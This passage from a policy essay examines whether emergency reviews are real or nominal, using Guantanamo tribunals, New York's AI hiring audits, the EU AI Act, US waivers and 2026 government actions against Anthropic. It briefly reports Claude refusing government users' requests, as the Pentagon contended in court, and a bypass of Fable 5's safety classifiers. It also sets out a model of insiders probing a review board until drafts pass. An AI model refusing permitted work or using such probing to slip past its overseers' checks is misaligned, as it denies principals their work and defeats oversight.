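The study also looked at what happened when prisoners won. In three of the 102 files that Denbeaux and colleagues reviewed for this point, a tribunal found that the prisoner was not, or was no longer, an enemy combatant. In each case, nobody told the prisoner that he had won, and the Pentagon convened new tribunals until one ruled against him. One prisoner won twice before losing at his third tribunal.

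In those three cases the first reviewers responded to the evidence, but somebody above them discarded their findings. Those tribunals would have done well on a seeded case. To catch this problem, an outsider has to check whether each adverse finding stood and whether the body under review can order a second opinion. The Pentagon did not rerun every hearing it lost, however, and 38 findings in the prisoners' favour stood.

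After the *Boumediene* ruling of 2008 opened the ordinary courts to the prisoners, federal judges in Washington began a stricter review of many of the same detentions, deciding whether the government had grounds to hold each person. *No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012) counted 46 such decisions. Prisoners won 20 of the first 34. These prisoners were not a random sample, and the judges applied different rules, but the 20 wins suggest that the tribunals had missed many weak cases.

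Then, in July 2010, an appeals court overturned one of those wins, in a case called *Al-Adahi*. Prisoners lost 11 of the next 12 decisions, and the appeals court later set aside the one win. If the prisoners' chances had stayed the same, a drop that large would happen by luck only about once in 400 times. The later cases may have been stronger for the government, but the judges also treated its claims differently. Before *Al-Adahi*, they had rejected 40 per cent of the government's main factual allegations, such as that a prisoner had attended a training camp. Afterwards they rejected 14 per cent, and more often did not say whether they believed an allegation.

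The review had the same form throughout, with independent judges, lawyers for the prisoners and written opinions. An outsider who checked it in 2009 would have correctly found it real, but that finding would have been badly out of date two years later.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of the software that employers use to score or rank job applicants. *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded, calls the city's law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and applicants or employees receive certain notices.

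None of these conditions depends on what the audit finds, so an employer can meet all three even if its tool favours men. Under this law, then, the audit is nominal by design, although a bad result might embarrass the employer or help someone who sues under another law. *Null Compliance* (2024) also points out that the audits look for only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

Employers largely decide whether the law covers them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. A company can avoid publishing an audit by saying that its managers give more weight to the interview. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The ministry could avoid review in a similar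 way if it could decide which of its decisions count as overrides.

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It received two complaints in two years, and when it looked at 32 companies it found one problem. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the same 32 companies had at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also made 12 test calls to see what happened to complaints, and only three went to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

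The test calls were simple seeded cases, and they affect how to read the two complaints. If most callers never reach the department, the number of complaints it receives is weak evidence of how employers behave. The 17 violations are only potential, so some may turn out not to be violations. Even so, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate.

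Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, called audits "rituals of verification" in a 1997 book. A regulator can easily check that a company has posted a document, but checking that the company's software treats people fairly is much harder. Everyone involved has a reason to settle for the document, because the company can show that it complied, the auditor gets a fee, and the regulator has something to count. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) cites Power's book for the related point that insisting on objectivity often produces systems whose paperwork is easy to check but whose real quality is hard to judge.

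### Learning what the board will pass

Review can become the kind of ritual Power describes even if nobody acts in bad faith. Peterson's argument is about deliberate abuse, where a new government inherits an honest compliance system and learns how to get bad decisions through it.

In Peterson's model, a fixed procedure either passes or flags each decision. The law is vague in places, so some harmful decisions can pass if officials describe them well. The new government tries one version after another, watches which get through, and uses those. Let p be the chance that a single draft passes, does real damage and lasts long enough to matter. If officials can try M drafts at each of N decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is

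1 − (1 − p)^(M × N).

Suppose each draft's chance of success, p, is only 1 per cent, and ten offices can each try 20 drafts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each office can try only two drafts, that chance falls to about 18 per cent.

Standard forms and fixed criteria raise p, because what worked once will work again elsewhere. They also help reviewers spot blatant abuse. Peterson concludes that the first steps towards standard procedures usually make a system safer, but that once blatant abuse has become rare and insiders gain more from the predictability than reviewers do, further steps can make it more dangerous. Better records don't have this drawback, because in the model they only help the reviewers.

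The ministry's adviser could learn in this way that the board clears any memo with a mention of an imminent attack, a request for 72 hours and an attached intelligence report. The adviser will then include all three in the next memo. The board may have been a real check when it began, but the ministry would have learned from its consistent decisions how to get past it.

Peterson offers no data, and much of the result follows from the assumption that stable criteria help insiders. Peterson accepts that precise rules can also shrink the vague area in which insiders search, and that the danger disappears if they shrink it fast enough. A flat ban on lists of people would do this. The argument applies better to a standard like "imminent threat", which officials can satisfy with the right words.

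If Peterson is right, the board should not comment on draft memos, and whoever writes its seeded cases should keep changing them. The criteria themselves should not be secret, because honest officials need to know what the law allows.

### Signs in the published decisions

A journalist or an opposition politician usually can't plant seeded cases and has only what the board publishes, so they can start with the reasons it gives. In two-thirds of the military detention decisions that Krebs coded for this, the judges did not mention how long the person had been in detention, which is hard to excuse in a review of detention. But anyone can pad out reasons. A state lawyer told Krebs that the whole process was "a copy-paste from the beginning to the end", and a language model can now write ten fluent pages in support of either result. A more useful test is whether the reasons address the facts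 that count against the board's decision. If 300 of the ministry's requests mention a march and none mentions a power station, the board should explain why it still believed the adviser. Reasons that would fit any other override equally well suggest that the review was nominal.

A real reviewer also tends to look for evidence beyond the official file. The Department of Justice (2008) told the Supreme Court that at Guantanamo, a military officer went through the government's files on each prisoner and presented "a subset of that material" to the tribunal. A tribunal that reads only the subset depends on the officer's choice. A board can pretend to look further by asking for a second folder that the ministry also chose, or for papers the board knows are harmless. The review is more convincing if the board gets evidence from someone the ministry doesn't control, such as the AI supplier's billing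 records, or makes a request that the ministry resists.

The time a review takes is easy to measure, but it is also easy to fake. If the board spends half an hour on the 412 requests, it has less than five seconds for each. But if it leaves the file in a drawer for 29 days and signs it on the thirtieth, it will appear to have taken a month. Hours of work are a better measure than days elapsed, although staff can inflate those too. Dated questions to the ministry, with its answers, are better still. A quick decision can also be proper, since a board doesn't need a month to decide whether it was right to shoot down a missile.

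A review that found something wrong should usually lead to a change in the rules. But the change may be cosmetic, such as an extra box on the adviser's form, or it may legalise what the ministry did, so that the next reviewers have nothing to object to. Outsiders can ask whether the new rule would have prevented or shortened the override that led to it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that New York's department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Repeating the 12 test calls would take little effort and would show whether it has kept that promise.

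## Where current AI emergency rules and cases fall

Seeded cases and refusal rates can expose a nominal review only after the reviewer has decided some cases. Most emergency rules for AI have little or no such record yet, so we have to judge them mainly by their wording: who reviews the decision, what the reviewer sees, and what the reviewer can undo or punish. These rules let officials use an AI system that a law or policy would otherwise keep from them. They weren't written with a model's refusal in mind, but they raise the same questions about what happens afterwards.

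### Two urgent routes in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The country must also have passed its own law allowing these uses. Police normally need approval first, but Article 5(3) lets them start without it in urgent cases.

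The act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing and border control. The supplier normally has to show that such a system meets the act's requirements before anyone puts it into service. Article 46(2) lets police and civil protection authorities skip this step in an emergency.

| | Live face recognition, Article 5(3) | High-risk systems, Article 46(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting first | Justified urgency, within one of the three exceptions | Exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety |
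| Deadline for requesting approval | Without undue delay, and within 24 hours | Without undue delay, during or after the use |
| Who decides | A judge, or an independent authority whose decision is binding | The national market surveillance authority |
| After a refusal | Stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs | Stop at once and discard all results and outputs |

On paper, Article 5(3) provides substantive review. The reviewer is independent of the police and may approve the use only on "objective evidence or clear indications" that it was necessary and proportionate. If the reviewer refuses, the police must delete what they obtained, which is a stronger remedy than the American wiretap rule offers.

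The EU AI Act's after-the-fact review of emergency face scanning has gaps. The police choose the evidence, and the act doesn't provide for anyone to argue the other side. The police must request authorisation within 24 hours, but the act sets no deadline for the decision, so unless national law adds one, they could keep scanning faces while they wait. Sanctions are also uncertain. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

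We also don't know how often judges will refuse. Britain's judicial commissioners, who have similar powers over urgent surveillance, hardly ever refuse. But the act requires national authorities to report each year how many requests reviewers decided and what the outcomes were, so outsiders should eventually be able to calculate a refusal rate.

Article 46(2) is weaker. It sets no deadline in hours or days. The authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and record-keeping. This test is mostly about the system's quality, so the ministry's system could pass it, as it could pass Caputo's audits.

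The act adds an unusual second check by requiring the authority to tell the European Commission and the other member states about each approval. They then have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the approval unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. But the notice can leave out sensitive operational data, so the Commission may not learn enough to object.

Review under Article 46(2) therefore seems to examine substantively whether the system works, but hardly at all whether there was an emergency. Approval also requires exceptional reasons, however, so a strict authority could examine the emergency too and refuse approval if the police had no such reasons.

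The ban on live face recognition has applied since February 2025, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for most systems, including those used by police, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until the rules apply, they don't require police to have a system assessed before using it, or to seek approval afterwards if they skip the assessment in an emergency.

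### The exclusion for national security

Neither route applies to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", because Article 2(3) excludes them from the act, whoever uses them. If the ministry's adviser describes an attack on the power grid as a matter of national security, the act requires neither approval nor deletion.

The exclusion creates an explicit legal black hole within the AI Act. National constitutions, national surveillance laws and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. How much protection the people on the list get will depend on the country they live in.

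The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion. If the ministry passed the list to ordinary police, who used the system to investigate vandalism at a march, the act would apply again to that use. Someone would still have to challenge the ministry's account of what it was doing. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties that governments had placed on telecoms companies, whereas the AI Act's exclusion also expressly covers private bodies. A regulator testing the exclusion would have to find that a security ministry's stated security reasons were not the real ones, which is the kind of ruling Vermeule expects reviewers to avoid.

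### Waivers inside the US government

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and keep people in charge of them.

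An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after concluding in writing that following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, track it, and reconsider it if circumstances change significantly.

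The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. The budget office is outside the agency but serves the same president. It receives a report, but the memo gives it no procedure for cancelling the waiver. The memo also has no rule for what should happen to a system's results if the waiver turns out to be unjustified. This arrangement alone offers only nominal review, though a person harmed by the system might be able to sue under another law.

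The memo does not cover national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, so officials who run them need no waiver and leave no record of one. For the systems it does cover, a defender could argue that skipping a test is less serious than lifting a refusal, and that a written decision about one named system is a useful record, much as Ackerman argues that even thin detention hearings are useful.

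The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review that every weapon must have.

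Some defensive weapons need no senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The Pentagon's rules therefore already contain a narrow version of the missile exception that Emil Michael discussed with Anthropic.

The deputy secretary's superiors could reverse a waiver, but nobody outside the executive branch can do so directly. Congress has required reports on autonomous weapons, and its committees can ask awkward questions, but they cannot cancel a waiver. The arrangement looks like a grey hole because lawyers must still approve the weapon, but they work for the department that wants it. Someone who trusts military lawyers to say no could reasonably consider it a stronger check than a grey hole. The waiver also applies to a type of weapon before anyone fires it, so a later inquiry into a particular strike might still be thorough.

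### The June order

In 2026 the US government twice used emergency or security powers against Anthropic. In June it restricted access to two models, and in the Pentagon dispute it punished the company for keeping its rules. Neither case was an override of an AI system's refusal, but both show what reviewers managed to see and do when officials acted first in the name of national security.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent dangerous requests to a weaker model. Only a small group of security and infrastructure organisations could use Mythos 5. Three days later, after a report that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United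 States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time. The department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chip technology to China, but the breadth of this one was new.

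The letter did cite two provisions as its legal basis, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

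Mayer Brown accepts that there were grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

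No review followed automatically. US export law also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a court could not simply ask whether the order was arbitrary. A challenger could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued partly on the first ground.

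On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass, according to Perez, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A judge who ruled more than 18 days after the ban began would have had no ban left to lift.

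The June order comes closest of all these arrangements to a legal black hole. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. No independent person ruled on those claims before the order ended. The department that issued the order also decided when the company had done enough.

The government could fairly answer that there was a statute, that the order was short, and that officials responded to a technical fix, which may have made users safer. But responding to a fix is different from examining whether the original order was justified, and the public still could not read the order.

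OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model the same month at the government's request. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the delay was based on voluntary agreements. An informal request like this can be even harder to review than a secret order, because there may be no legal decision to challenge.

### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic received much more review. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws.

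The first law, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees. Ordinary federal courts can review the decision.

The second, section 4713 of title 41, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The department normally has to notify the company and hear its response before acting. But if the secretary decides that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the hearing can wait until "as soon as practicable" after the urgent matter is over. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review the decision, and the company has 60 days to apply. This law therefore has a true emergency route with an after-the-fact hearing, but no fixed deadline for holding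 it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under the first law. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The government filed the whole official record in public, so there was no closed evidence. The justification was essentially a four-page memo that Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

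Other safeguards had produced documents but little scrutiny. Hegseth declared in writing that no less intrusive measure was available, but Judge Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered one. Six congressional committees received identical letters that left out the explanation the law requires, and Congress did not ask for more. An outsider who checked only whether the written finding and the letters existed could have counted both requirements as met.

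The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic has no such access, and the government stopped relying on the memo's claim during the case. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked beforehand. She also admitted an email from outside the official record, in which Michael told Dario Amodei, the day after the designation, that a contract was "very close".

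She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, had denied the company a fair hearing, and had broken the first law. Her review was substantive. She tested the government's reasons against the facts, and the government lost because the two did not match.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the directives and other messages that blacklisted Anthropic, according to TechSpot, and she refused to delay the order by even a week. But Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers, and that a government lawyer said it intended to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September. The ruling penalised no official. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal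 retaliation*.

The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, because it gave more weight to the military's choices during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The appeals court majority also considered Michael's concerns but gave them more credit. It stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority accepted the lack of a hearing because the department had told Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March,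 until 19 March.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. An American supplier that disputes a contract is hard to classify as "an adversary" but much easier to classify as "any person". The courts also differed on urgency. Judge Lin wanted a specific reason for the government to act before hearing from Anthropic and found none, while the appeals court was satisfied with a hearing afterwards. The same disagreement could arise over any AI override, because a ministry that skips approval will say that the later review makes up for it.

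The second ruling is a grey hole if it lets nearly any supplier who insists on its terms count as a risk, because the review will then rarely stop anything. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

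But the majority gave reasons specific to Anthropic, such as the tasks Claude had refused, and one of the three judges dissented. The ruling looks like real but very deferential review. Later cases will show whether a company with no history of refusals would fare better.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

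For now, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott but remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Lin could not block the designation under the second law, so the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of that supply chain. If the ministry's adviser could lift the refusal under either of two emergency laws, one with a strict reviewer and one with a lenient reviewer, the adviser would choose the law with the lenient reviewer or cite both.

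At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. That would have been much closer to an override. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has had to decide how to review such an order, or what should happen to any work Claude did under an order later found unlawful.
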